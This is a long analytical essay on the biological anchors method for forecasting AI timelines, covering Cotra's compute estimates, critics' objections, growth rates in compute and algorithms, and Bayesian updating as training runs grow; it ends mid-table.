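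Intelligence may also have evolved on Earth by luck. People can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so its success here doesn't show that it usually succeeds. Sandberg and colleagues allowed the fraction of planets with life that develop intelligence to range from 0.001 to 1. At the low end, if every attempt took as much compute as Earth's, simulating evolution until it produced intelligence would take about a thousand attempts on average, or 1e44 FLOP.

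In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the compute needed to simulate the environment, but made little headway and turned to energy instead. The researcher Ege Erdil had converted the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun into FLOP, assuming the least energy per FLOP that physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt considered this a large overestimate of how efficiently living things compute. They converted the energy at the efficiency of the human brain, which gave 6e40 FLOP, and at that of the whole human body, which gave 2e40 FLOP. They regard both figures as conservative, since most animals probably process information less efficiently than people do.

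These figures are close to Cotra's 1e41, but they aren't a firm ceiling. The Earth intercepts about 1.7e17 watts of sunlight. Over 600 million years, at 1e15 FLOP/s for every 20 watts, that would amount to more than 1e47 FLOP. The lower figures are right only if less than a millionth of the sunlight went into animal life, and that fraction is uncertain. Even if they are right, moving from 1e41 to 2e40 lowers the ceiling by 0.7 orders of magnitude, while a detailed environment or an unusually lucky planet could raise it by three to seven.

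### The floor, and the check from animals

No route supplies a lower bound in the same way, because there may always be another that needs less compute. Yudkowsky is confident that a skilled designer could build a human-level mind with fewer FLOP/s than the brain uses. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do in sequence. A fast sequential machine can simulate a slow parallel one with the same number of operations, but the reverse isn't generally true. Synapses are also noisy, so an exact calculation takes many more synapses than transistors.

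He adds that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy for its computation. This is weaker evidence, since a brain could waste energy on each operation even if every operation were necessary. To illustrate where he thinks progress could lead, he imagines a textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995.

Karnofsky takes Yudkowsky to mean that human-level AI will run on software well over 100 times as efficient as the brain's. He wouldn't bet on that for AI developed in the coming decades, even if it is possible in principle. A lower bound of this kind is a judgement about how quickly researchers will find good designs.

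Cotra offers a check on that judgement. If her comparison between brains and machines were wrong by ten orders of magnitude, current models would resemble animals far simpler or far cleverer than those with brains of similar size. AlphaStar has about 1e8 parameters, a tenth as many as a honeybee has synapses, according to *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. An error of ten orders of magnitude would make it equivalent to either a hundredth of a synapse or at least a thousand human brains, and neither fits a program that plays one game very well. Kokotajlo compares it to "a tiny game-playing insect" that opponents can sometimes fool repeatedly with the same trick. Karnofsky suggests that watts would also deserve more attention if AI had begun to show insect-like abilities when using about as much power as an insect.

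These comparisons may be circular. Kokotajlo was surprised to learn how small AlphaStar was, and he offers its size to put its abilities in perspective. Someone who had heard that it was the size of a mouse's brain might have found its abilities mouse-like. GPT-3, with about 1e11 parameters, falls between a bee's brain and a person's in size. It writes essays, which no animal can do, but it couldn't fly to a flower and back as a bee does. There is no agreed scale for comparing the abilities of animals and programs, so an observer who already knows a model's size can usually find a resemblance to fit.

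The check can still rule out very large errors. The worm's 7,000 connections and the human brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses are about ten or eleven orders of magnitude apart, so an error of ten orders would be about as large as the whole gap between worm and human. The check can't rule out an error of three orders, which is roughly the difference between a bee and a mouse, because nobody can say with confidence which of those AlphaStar is more like. The comparison also doesn't test the horizon length, which contributed most to the spread in training compute.

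A similar comparison would have given reason to doubt Moravec's forecast. Yudkowsky has an imaginary Moravec argue in 1988 that people should find it fairly easy to configure as much computation as evolution needed. Yudkowsky answers that, if this were true, the supercomputers of the time should have come closer to matching the vision and agility of spiders.

### Did the method work?

In his 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander offers two explanations for what he sees as the success of the middle of Cotra's range. The method may have worked as intended, with many anchors, more weight on the plausible ones and an average close to the truth, or Cotra may have been lucky. He finds it hard to tell. In her favour, he notes that more computation has driven progress since 2020 and that no new paradigm has made FLOP irrelevant. He also thinks that the anchors fit how far AI has come and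 how far it feels as if it still has to go. But here he is comparing the range with an impression. Nobody has measured the true requirement, so we can't yet say how close the middle of the range is to it.

The reply on LessWrong, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, criticises how Cotra arrived at her numbers. A Fermi estimate multiplies several rough guesses and often comes out close. If five guesses are each wrong by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of four to five. The writer's own Fermi estimate of the number of car dealerships in the United States is about 6,000, when the real number is 60,000. The method works only when every guess is roughly right. Averaging several anchors likewise reduces error if each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but not if the anchors came from reasoning unconnected to reality.

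The writer's main example is nematodes, which account for more than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor. The writer sees no connection between what individual nematodes compute and how humans evolved. In the writer's view, Cotra's decision to keep such a figure casts doubt on the rest of her reasoning. Alexander's answer that the extremes cancel out doesn't remove that doubt. An economist might forecast growth of 2.5%, with a 10th percentile of −100% in case of the Second Coming and a 90th percentile of ten million per cent in case aliens share their technology. The middle looks sensible, but a prime minister would have good reason to distrust it.

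If the figure is used as an upper bound, including unnecessary worms only makes the bound higher, which is an error on the safe side. But Cotra also centred one of her hypotheses on the figure, and the objection has force against that use.

The two sides also disagree about whether the paradigm has changed. Since 2024, developers have improved their models partly by letting them use more computation when answering. Alexander considers this relevant but too small to be the kind of shift Yudkowsky predicted. The LessWrong writer thinks it explains much of the recent speed-up, and says that GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier version used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Either way, developers can now trade training compute for computation at the time of use, so the training requirement depends on how much computation they are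 willing to pay for when the model is used.

### A respectable answer

Some critics suspect that Cotra's inputs were skewed towards an acceptable result. Yudkowsky cited the writer Charles Platt's observation that AI forecasters always put success thirty years away. Cotra's median in 2020 was about 2050, and Yudkowsky joked that he had been wondering which adjustable parameters had produced such an exact match. Karnofsky replied that his own median was forty years away, that several people he knew had read the same analysis and arrived at fifteen years or less, and that past forecasts don't follow Platt's rule very closely.

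A commenter on Alexander's 2026 essay revived the idea. Alexander blames Cotra's late date largely on one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. The commenter wondered whether, if she had got that rate right, she would have changed something else to keep the conclusion respectable, through motivated reasoning rather than deliberate deception. Alexander doubted it. He said that only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed, and that the date would still have been too late if she had rounded its result the other way. The commenter pointed out that when Cotra later shortened her forecast, she listed about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so she did have room to adjust.

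Her own figures confirm it, since changing one probability to another value she considered reasonable would have raised her median by more than three orders of magnitude. That doesn't show that she used this freedom to reach a date she liked, and the commenter concedes that such a suspicion is very hard to disprove. A forecaster could guard against it by committing to every input before calculating a date. Readers can change the inputs in Cotra's published spreadsheet to see how far the answer moves, but the spreadsheet doesn't show how she chose her own inputs.

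## What does the range imply about when human-level AI could arrive?

To turn a compute requirement into a date, a forecaster also needs to know how much compute developers use now and how fast that amount grows. If growth is steady,

years until there is enough compute = log10(requirement / current compute) / log10(yearly growth factor).

Dividing the number of orders of magnitude of compute still to cover by the number gained per year gives the years until an estimate is reached. Dividing the width of a range of estimates by the same rate gives the span of years it covers. For example, if effective compute doubles every year, a range four orders of magnitude wide spans about thirteen years.

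In 2020 the largest training runs used a little over 1e23 FLOP and Cotra's median estimate of the requirement was near 1e35, a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude. She assumed roughly that spending on the largest run would grow 1.4-fold a year, that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years (a 1.32-fold yearly gain), and that algorithms would become 1.3 times as efficient each year. Together these give 2.4-fold yearly growth in effective compute. Epoch AI later estimated yearly growth of 3.6-fold for physical compute and 3.0-fold for algorithms, which together give 10.7-fold.

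| Growth in effective compute | Orders gained per year | Years to cross 12 orders | Date, starting from 2020 | Years to cross 17 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4x (Cotra's factors) | 0.38 | 32 | 2052 | 45 |
| 4.7x (Epoch's physical compute, Cotra's algorithms) | 0.67 | 18 | 2038 | 25 |
| 5.5x (Cotra's physical compute, Epoch's algorithms) | 0.74 | 16 | 2036 | 23 |
| 10.7x (Epoch's factors) | 1.03 | 12 | 2032 | 17 |

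The requirement is the same in every row, yet the dates differ by up to twenty years. To get the 2032 date at Cotra's growth rate, a forecaster would have to lower the requirement from 1e35 to about 3e27 FLOP. The error in the growth rate therefore moved the date as much as if the requirement had been wrong by seven or eight orders of magnitude.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander thinks, for a similar reason, that the choice of horizon length matters little compared with the growth rate when compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. That depends on which growth rate is right. Cotra's medians for the short-horizon and long-horizon hypotheses are seven orders of magnitude apart, which is about seven years of growth at Epoch's rate but eighteen at hers. For a forecaster who trusted her rate, the choice of horizon mattered almost as much as the growth rate.

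### What went wrong with the growth rate?

Alexander mainly blames algorithmic progress. He thinks Cotra was close on spending and prices, though she ignored the fact that developers were letting training runs go on for longer. The table suggests that physical compute deserves nearly as much of the blame. Correcting only the algorithmic factor brings the date forward by about fifteen years, and correcting only physical compute brings it forward by about fourteen. (The two gains add up to more than twenty years because each saves less time once the other has already shortened the journey.)

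His essay also says Cotra and Davidson expected 3.6-fold growth a year, but that figure is Epoch's factor for physical compute alone and doesn't fit their models. At that rate, the central case would end in about 2042, a decade before Cotra's median. The original settings of Davidson's model imply about 2.5-fold growth a year, close to the 2.4-fold that Cotra's factors give.

The comparison comes from John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model. Alexander reports that the model predicts human-level AI in 2030 with Epoch's numbers, but Crox changed more than the growth rates. Epoch's growth rates alone moved the date at which AI could automate the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the training requirement, measured with 2022 algorithms, from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, because he judged that the AI systems of 2024 could already do between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks. Both changes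 together gave late 2028, and Crox arrived at 2030 as his average after allowing for slower growth and other uncertainties. Faster growth therefore accounts for only about half of the shift.

Changing the growth rates moves the date by five or six years in Davidson's model, but by twenty in the table. In his model, investment and research accelerate as AI becomes useful, so a slow start delays the date by fewer years than it would in a forecast with constant growth.

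### Cotra's dates

According to Alexander's 2022 review on Astral Codex Ten, in Cotra's model there was a 10% chance that somebody could afford the training run needed for transformative AI by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and a nearly 80% chance by 2100. Building the system and putting it to work would take longer.

The central case also ends in 2052, but this is partly a coincidence, because Cotra didn't assume constant growth. At 2.4-fold growth a year, developers would reach even the evolution anchor's 1e41 FLOP by about 2067, and the probability by 2100 would be close to 90%. Cotra's probability is lower partly because she capped the total gain from better algorithms at two orders of magnitude for the lifetime and short-horizon hypotheses, three for the genome and medium-horizon ones, four for the long-horizon one and five for evolution.

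She also published cautious and aggressive versions of the forecast:

| | Cautious | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Chance by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median date | 2090 | 2050 (rounded) | 2040 |

The columns show the settings she found defensible, not the ends of a confidence interval. The chance by 2036 varies by a factor of more than twenty, and the chance by 2100 by a factor of 1.5. Developers would have crossed much of the range by 2100 under any of these settings, but only the lower part by 2036. How much probability they would have crossed by then depends on the weights of the hypotheses that require less compute and on a few years of growth. A wide range of requirements therefore leaves the near-term probability much more open to dispute than the probability by 2100.

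Cotra warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that introduced the work, that her numbers were "very much in flux". Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her reasons included a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility that training on short tasks might be enough, and the surprising speed of recent progress. The new figure for 2036 was almost double her earlier best guess but still within the 2% to 45% range.

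### How fast do algorithms improve?

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three and a half years, depending on the hypothesis. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test such as image classification, but could not yet do this for a transformative model because nobody had trained one. Progress on such a model might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

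Her adjustment explains only part of the error. If she had kept the 16-month figure, effective compute would have grown about 3.1-fold a year and the central case would have ended in about 2044, eight years earlier than with her own rate but still twelve years later than with Epoch's. The larger problem was the choice of task. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress can vary by an order of magnitude depending on whether researchers look at an easy task, where they have already made the simple improvements, or a hard one. The 16-month figure came from matching AlexNet, which was an easy task.

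Epoch's threefold yearly gain corresponds to a halving time of about seven and a half months. That estimate rests on few data points, and better training data can look like better algorithms. Some researchers now think threefold is too low for catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. In a LessWrong discussion involving Shah, one participant put catch-up progress at roughly tenfold to thirtyfold a year (1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude). The participant's earlier figure of threefold had counted only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text.

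Putting thirtyfold straight into the formula would be a mistake, because some catch-up gains come from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one that must already exist. With Epoch's 3.6-fold growth in physical compute, the central case would end in late 2027 if gains are tenfold and in late 2025 if they are thirtyfold. A forecaster therefore has to decide how much of the catch-up rate also applies at the frontier, where there is no stronger model to copy.

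The two growth rates are also not independent. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* distinguishes improvements that help models of every size from those that help only at large scale. Layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network in a steady range, sped up training even on the small networks of 2016. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs to keep track of earlier text, brought little benefit to the small models on which researchers first tested it in 2019. It became important only when models grew large enough for memory to be a serious constraint. If many of the best improvements help only at large scale, then algorithmic progress measured while compute is growing rapidly will be partly a result of that growth.

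### How long can the growth last?

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by then, about ten thousand times the size of GPT-4's. The researchers estimated what each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | Largest feasible run by 2030 (FLOP) | Width (orders) |
|---|---|---|
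| Power at a single site | 1e28 to 3e29 | 1.5 |
| Power across several US regions | 2e28 to 2e30 | 2.0 |
| Supply of AI chips | 1e29 to 5e30 | 1.7 |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 | 3.5 |
| Delays in passing data through the model | 3e30 to 1e32 | 1.5 |

Power is most likely to be the first constraint on larger training runs. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 4e25 FLOP to train, on a cluster that needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. But Epoch expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to halve the energy needed, and runs to last three times as long. With these changes, the larger run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. At the time, all the data centres in the United States together used about 20 gigawatts on average.

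Physical limits up to 2030 are thus known to within a few orders of magnitude. Converting them into effective compute reintroduces uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, 2e29 FLOP in 2030 would be worth about 1e34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, one order of magnitude below Cotra's median. At the 1.3-fold annual gains she assumes, it would be worth only about 3e30. People who agree about the limits on power and chip production could still disagree by more than three and a half orders of magnitude about how much of the range developers will have crossed by 2030.

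Epoch's analysis covers what is feasible, not whether companies will pay for it. A developer that spends $1 billion on a training run and increases its spending 2.5-fold a year reaches $100 billion after five years and $10 trillion after ten, roughly a tenth of annual world output. In his 2025 review, Crox expected growth to become hard to finance from about 2030, when leading companies would each need hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres. In his central scenario, growth in physical compute slows from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year.

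The trend also depends on which models one counts. A footnote in *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* puts GPT-5's training compute at about 5e25 FLOP, against 2e25 for GPT-4. These figures come from an AI model's summary of Epoch's estimates, so they are second-hand at best. If they are right, the training compute of OpenAI's flagship grew 2.5-fold in almost two and a half years, whereas growth of 3.6-fold a year would have multiplied it by about twenty. The same footnote gives more than 1e26 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released before GPT-5, so compute had grown faster for its largest training run than for its flagship.

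### What a slowdown does to the dates

Once developers can't raise spending faster than the economy grows, physical compute can grow only through falling prices and economic growth. If compute per dollar improves 35% a year, the figure Crox uses, and the economy grows 3%, physical compute grows about 1.39-fold a year, or 0.14 orders of magnitude. Epoch's figure of 3.6-fold a year is 0.56 orders of magnitude, four times as much. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion, effective compute would gain one order of magnitude every four years instead of every year.

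Suppose the compute required for human-level AI is equally likely to lie in any of the next twelve orders of magnitude, a probability of 8.3% each. Suppose also that developers increase their compute by one order of magnitude a year for four years, and then by one every four years.

| | Steady growth | Growth slows after four years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year, years 1 to 4 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Chance per year after that | 8.3% | 2.1% |
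| Years until the chance reaches 50% | 6 | 12 |
| Years to cross the last 8 orders | 8 | 32 |
| Middle 80% of dates (years from now) | 1.2 to 10.8 | 1.2 to 31.2 |

Both columns assume the same beliefs about how much compute is required, but the slowdown triples the range of dates. It also makes the distribution lopsided, with a third of the probability in the first four years and the rest spread thinly over the following three decades. A forecaster can therefore say, without contradiction, that the next few years are unusually likely to bring human-level AI and that it will probably take much longer.

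How much a slowdown in compute would delay human-level AI depends on whether algorithmic progress slows too. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year while physical compute grew 1.39-fold, the last eight orders of magnitude would take 13 years instead of about 32. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which require compute, so slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. The paper applies this model to the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, which doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and suggests that growth in compute drove the trend.

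They also point out that their assumption is contestable. It excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more hardware. In Crox's central run of Davidson's model, effective compute jumps by about ten orders of magnitude in two years as AI takes over research. With a jump like that, orders of magnitude could not be converted into years at a steady rate. But most of the jump comes after AI can already do all the research itself, so it brings the date of human-level AI forward only a little and mainly speeds up what comes after.

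### Does the forecast only restate Moore's law?

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. If it does, there will eventually be enough compute for anything, including a re-run of evolution. Nostalgebraist tested this by varying the assumed improvement in hardware prices. The model's probability of transformative AI by 2100 was 34% with no further improvement, 52% with about three orders of magnitude, and 78% with the roughly seven that Cotra assumed.

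Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that continued hardware progress is one of many background assumptions, like no meteor hitting the Earth, and that the model is useful for calculating a date given that assumption. The meteor comparison is too generous, because reasonable people disagree about the rate of hardware progress, and it changes the forecast by 44 percentage points. But the same figures show that the forecast is more than a restatement of Moore's law. Each tenfold drop in hardware prices adds about six points, as expected when a forecaster spreads her belief over about seventeen orders of magnitude, and about a third of the probability remains without any price drop.

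Nostalgebraist's objection is strongest against forecasts for the second half of the century, when spending has stopped outgrowing the economy and price improvements must provide much more of the growth. With Cotra's growth factors, falling prices supply nearly four of the twelve orders of magnitude in the central case. If prices improve 35% and effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, they supply only about one and a half, because spending and better algorithms supply the rest sooner.

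Karnofsky concluded that even the requirements of the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses would probably become affordable this century. A 2022 LessWrong post, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, called this an inaccurate reading of her report. A reader replied to the post that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. A factory that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC opened in 2020 cost $17 billion. If both trends continued, by about 2080 a single factory would cost as much as the world economy produces in a year. The strain would begin long before that, since one factory would cost 1% of world output by about 2047, five years before Cotra's median date.

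### The missing uncertainty about growth

In his 2022 post *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research wrote that he thought Cotra's model was overconfident. Cotra had given the compute requirement a very wide distribution, but she entered the rates at which prices fall and algorithms improve as single numbers. Hobbhahn thought these rates should have been distributions that change over time.

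A rough calculation shows that the chance of reaching human-level AI by 2036 depends heavily on how fast compute grows. Suppose the requirement is spread log-uniformly from 1e29 to 1e41 FLOP, roughly the middle 80% of the simplified version of Cotra's distribution. If compute grows 2.4-fold a year from 1e23 FLOP in 2020, developers have barely entered this range by 2036, and the chance that they have reached the requirement is below 1%. At 10.7-fold growth, the chance is about 87%. A forecaster who gives the faster rate a 10% chance and the slower rate 90% gets an overall probability of about 9%, more than ten times the figure for the slower rate alone. Nearly all of that 9% comes from the possibility that compute grows at the faster rate.

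Hobbhahn also adjusted Cotra's inputs. He assumed that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 1.3 to 1.6 years, put the FLOP/s of a transformative model at about a third of the brain's instead of ten times the brain's, and moved some weight from the evolution and genome hypotheses to the others. This gave a median of 2036. His personal distribution was wider than the model's, to allow for wars, economic crises and anything else he had left out, and had a median of 2041. By December 2023 he had moved his estimate to 2030 or earlier. He also withdrew the one objection that had made his dates later, that hardware progress would slow, because he had overlooked the gains from lower-precision arithmetic.

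Alexander thinks distributions for the growth rates might have let a formal sensitivity analysis identify algorithmic progress as a crucial input. They probably would have, but the resulting dates might still have been wrong. The fastest rate among the studies Cotra cited was a halving of the required compute every 13 months, which with her other factors puts the central case in about 2042. A distribution covering only the rates published by 2020 would have left out the threefold yearly gains that Epoch later measured. To include them, she would have had to allow that every study available to her might have measured the wrong kind of task.

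## What does passing through part of the range teach us?

AI developers have moved a long way up the range since 2020, and nobody has yet shown a system that does everything a person can. Each level of compute they pass without success should lower the probability that human-level AI requires that amount and raise the probability that it requires some other amount. It is less obvious which other amounts should become more probable, or how far up the range developers have come.

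### Cotra's discount in 2020

Cotra already had to make this kind of correction in 2020, because some of her hypotheses gave a good deal of probability to amounts of compute that companies could afford. She set the probability of any requirement below 1e23 FLOP to zero. That was roughly the size of the AlphaStar run, the largest of 2019, which had transformed nothing. She left her curves unchanged above 1e27 FLOP. Between these two points she applied a discount that faded evenly on the logarithmic scale:

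share of probability kept = (log10(requirement) − 23) / 4.

A requirement of 1e24 FLOP therefore kept a quarter of its probability, 1e25 kept half and 1e26 kept three quarters. The lifetime hypothesis lost about 30% of its probability, the short-horizon hypothesis about 10%, and the others less than 5%. Finally, she renormalised each curve, multiplying everything that was left by the same factor so that the total was 100% again.

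By 2020, nobody had tried a training run of 1e25 or 1e26 FLOP. AlphaStar cost about $1 million to train, and 1e27 FLOP would have cost about $10 billion at Cotra's 2020 price. She reasoned that if a run between those sizes could have produced a transformative model, some company would have paid for it. This is weaker evidence than a failed attempt, because it assumes that companies could tell in advance which runs would be worth the money. GPT-4 later took about 2e25 FLOP, which would have cost $200 million at the same price. A run of that size in 2020 would have produced a weaker model, because the algorithms were worse, but the model would probably still have been valuable, and no company had paid for such a run.

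A hypothesis that loses probability in this way also becomes less credible as a whole, because it predicted something that didn't happen. If the lifetime hypothesis had started with a weight of 7%, losing 30% of its probability would have reduced that to about 5%, the weight Cotra gave it. However, she set her weights by judgement and described this correction as almost a factor of two, while a loss of 30% makes it a factor of 1.4.

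Her whole distribution, including the lower limit of 1e23 FLOP, applies only to 2020 algorithms, so developers who repeat an old training run with new methods are testing a level that nobody has tested before.

### Six orders out of seventeen

Suppose the compute requirement is equally likely to lie in any of seventeen orders of magnitude, and developers pass the lowest six without reaching human-level AI. Eleven orders remain, so the chance that the requirement lies in the next one rises from 1/17 (5.9%) to 1/11 (9.1%). Developers have gained log2(17/11), or about 0.6, bits of information.

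If the requirement must lie somewhere in the seventeen orders, the chance for the next order keeps rising until it reaches 100% at the last one. A forecaster who reserves 10% for requirements above the range, as Cotra did, gets a different result:

| Orders passed without success | Chance for the next order, nothing reserved | Chance for the next order, 10% reserved | Chance that the requirement is above the range |
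|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 6 | 9.1% | 7.8% | 15% |
| 12 | 20% | 14.5% | 27% |
| 16 | 100% | 35% | 65% |

Each failure to reach human-level AI at one level of compute makes success at the next level more likely, but it also raises the probability that the whole range is too low. A forecaster who expects success soon and one who thinks the method is hopeless can therefore both cite the same failures as evidence.

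The table also assumes that developers would have noticed if a level of compute had been enough. If there is only an 80% chance that they would have found the right way to use it by now, each of the six lower orders of magnitude keeps a fifth of its probability. The chance for the next order is then 8.2% instead of 9.1%, and there is a 10% chance that developers already have enough compute but haven't worked out how to use it.

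Developers have done the least testing of the compute levels they reached most recently. Epoch AI estimates that the first model trained with more than 1e26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. If trends continue, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. Thirty models would be a better test of that level than one, but they wouldn't be thirty independent tests if most of them used nearly the same recipe.

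### Where should the lost probability go?

Renormalising divides the lost probability among the remaining levels in proportion to what each already had. In discussing the upper end of the range, Kokotajlo and the reviewers of his post on twelve extra orders of magnitude disagreed about whether this is right. If the post convinces a reader that 1e35 FLOP, about twelve orders of magnitude above the largest runs of 2020, would probably be enough, that reader has to move probability from requirements above 1e35 to lower ones.

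Kokotajlo compared this to guessing how much steel a new bridge will need. Someone who knows little about bridges might guess anything from 100 to a billion tons, then learn that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons. They should spread the probability they had given to higher amounts proportionally across all the lower amounts, rather than concentrate it just below 450,000 tons. If the seven orders of magnitude were equally likely at first, about 3.65 of them remain, and the chance that the bridge needs between 100 and 1,000 tons rises from 14% to 27%.

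The reviewing side used a game with two coins to show how proportional sharing can fail. A player scores 1 if the first coin lands heads, 2 if the first lands tails and the second heads, and 3 if both land tails. The chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. If the player sees that the second coin is heads, a score of 3 is impossible. Sharing its 25% between the other two scores in proportion to their chances would raise the chance of a 1 to 67%. But the coins are independent, so the chance of a 1 should stay at 50%, and the whole 25% should go to a score of 2.

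Kokotajlo pointed out that renormalisation still works if the player lists all four combinations of the coins, because the second coin also rules out half of the ways to score 1. Both sides were applying the same rule:

new probability of a level ∝ old probability × chance of seeing the evidence if that level is the requirement.

Proportional sharing is correct when the evidence is equally likely under all the remaining levels. A forecaster might give 20% to the first six orders of magnitude above the training runs of 2020, 30% to the next six and 50% to anything higher, and then conclude that twelve orders have an 80% chance of being enough.

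| Orders above the largest runs of 2020 | Before | After, shared in proportion | After, if the evidence doesn't concern the lowest six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 20% | 32% | 20% |
| 7 to 12 | 30% | 48% | 60% |
| More than 12 | 50% | 20% | 20% |

The last column applies to someone who thinks six orders of magnitude would be enough only if techniques combined in some surprisingly powerful way. Kokotajlo's scenarios rely on straightforward scaling, so they aren't evidence for or against such a surprise.

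Kokotajlo thought that putting more than 60% of the probability between seven and twelve orders of magnitude was overconfident. In the last column, each of those orders gets 10% on average. If the 20% above them covers another six orders, each of those gets about 3%, so the probability drops by two thirds just past the twelfth order. He didn't think anyone knew enough about AI to justify such a drop. He also argued that most of his reasons for expecting twelve orders to be enough apply almost as well to ten or eleven, which shifts some of the probability toward fewer orders. In his view, someone who gives twelve orders an 80% chance of being enough should give nine at least 50% and six at least about 25%.

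The two sides came closer but never fully agreed. Kokotajlo conceded that new evidence might not affect all the remaining levels equally. The reviewing side expected the right answer for the lowest orders of magnitude to lie between the two methods' results, which are 20% and 32% in this example.

Proportional sharing is exactly right for levels passed from below if the failure is the only evidence. A run of 1e30 FLOP fails whether the requirement is 1e33 or 1e40, so its failure doesn't favour either. But developers also see what the failed system can do. Suppose eleven equally likely orders of magnitude remain, and the observed abilities are five times as likely if the requirement lies in the next three as if it lies higher. The probability of those three rises from 27% to 65%. If the abilities are instead a fifth as likely, it falls to 7%. A system's abilities therefore matter much more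 than the fact that it isn't yet human-level.

### How far have developers come?

The largest training run for which Epoch AI has published an estimate is Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, at about 5e26 FLOP. Leading developers rarely disclose their training compute, but unofficial estimates based on the hardware available to them put the largest pre-training runs of 2026 at about 1.3e27 FLOP. Epoch's trend for leading language models, about fivefold growth a year, would give 2.5e27 FLOP by the middle of 2026, which is only 0.3 orders of magnitude above the unofficial estimates.

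Converting them into 2020 terms adds a much larger uncertainty. For algorithmic progress, the table uses Cotra's assumption, Epoch's threefold estimate and two faster rates. The higher of those two is within the tenfold to thirtyfold range suggested for catch-up progress. The table counts five years of progress for Grok 4 and six for the 2026 run.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Grok 4, in 2020 terms (FLOP) | Run of 1.3e27 in 2026, in 2020 terms (FLOP) | Orders from the 2026 run to 1e35 | Orders to the new median, after removing the levels passed |
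|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 2e27 | 6e27 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| 3x | 1e29 | 9e29 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 6x | 4e30 | 6e31 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| 16x | 5e32 | 2e34 | 0.7 | 4.2 |

Even without Cotra's low rate, Grok 4's position is uncertain by 3.6 orders of magnitude, and the 2026 run's by 4.4. The uncertainty grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year because the gap between threefold and sixteenfold annual progress compounds. So even if people knew the exact FLOP of every training run, they could still become less sure of where developers are on the scale.

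The last column, based on the simplified version of Cotra's mixture, takes the lack of success so far into account. At threefold algorithmic progress a year, developers have passed about 14% of the probability, and removing it moves the median from 1e35 to 1e36 FLOP. At sixteenfold progress, they have passed 45%, and the median moves to about 3e38. The faster algorithms have improved, the more levels of compute have already failed, and the higher the requirement is likely to be. The remaining distance to the median therefore varies much less after the update, from 4.2 to 6.0 orders of magnitude across the three faster rates, compared with 0.7 to 5.0 before it. If physical compute kept growing fivefold a year, developers would cover that distance in about two years at the fastest rate and about five at the threefold rate.

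These figures treat every compute level already passed as definitely too low for human-level AI, and use no evidence about what current systems can do. They also assume, perhaps wrongly, that the largest run is the furthest along. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reports that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model but wasn't judged markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Some people suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. Measured by the compute they would have needed with 2020 algorithms, the smaller models might have been further up the range.

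### Measuring progress by prediction error

More computation and better algorithms both reduce a language model's loss, the measure of prediction error used in the direct approach. Loss can therefore measure a model's progress without an estimate of either. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using loss to compare developers' progress and to set shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's own figures for log-perplexity, another name for the same kind of loss, measured on a fixed sample of company code that the models had not seen in training.

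Two Indian newspapers reported the details, the Free Press Journal in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* and the Hindustan Times in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*:

| Log-perplexity | Abilities that OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|
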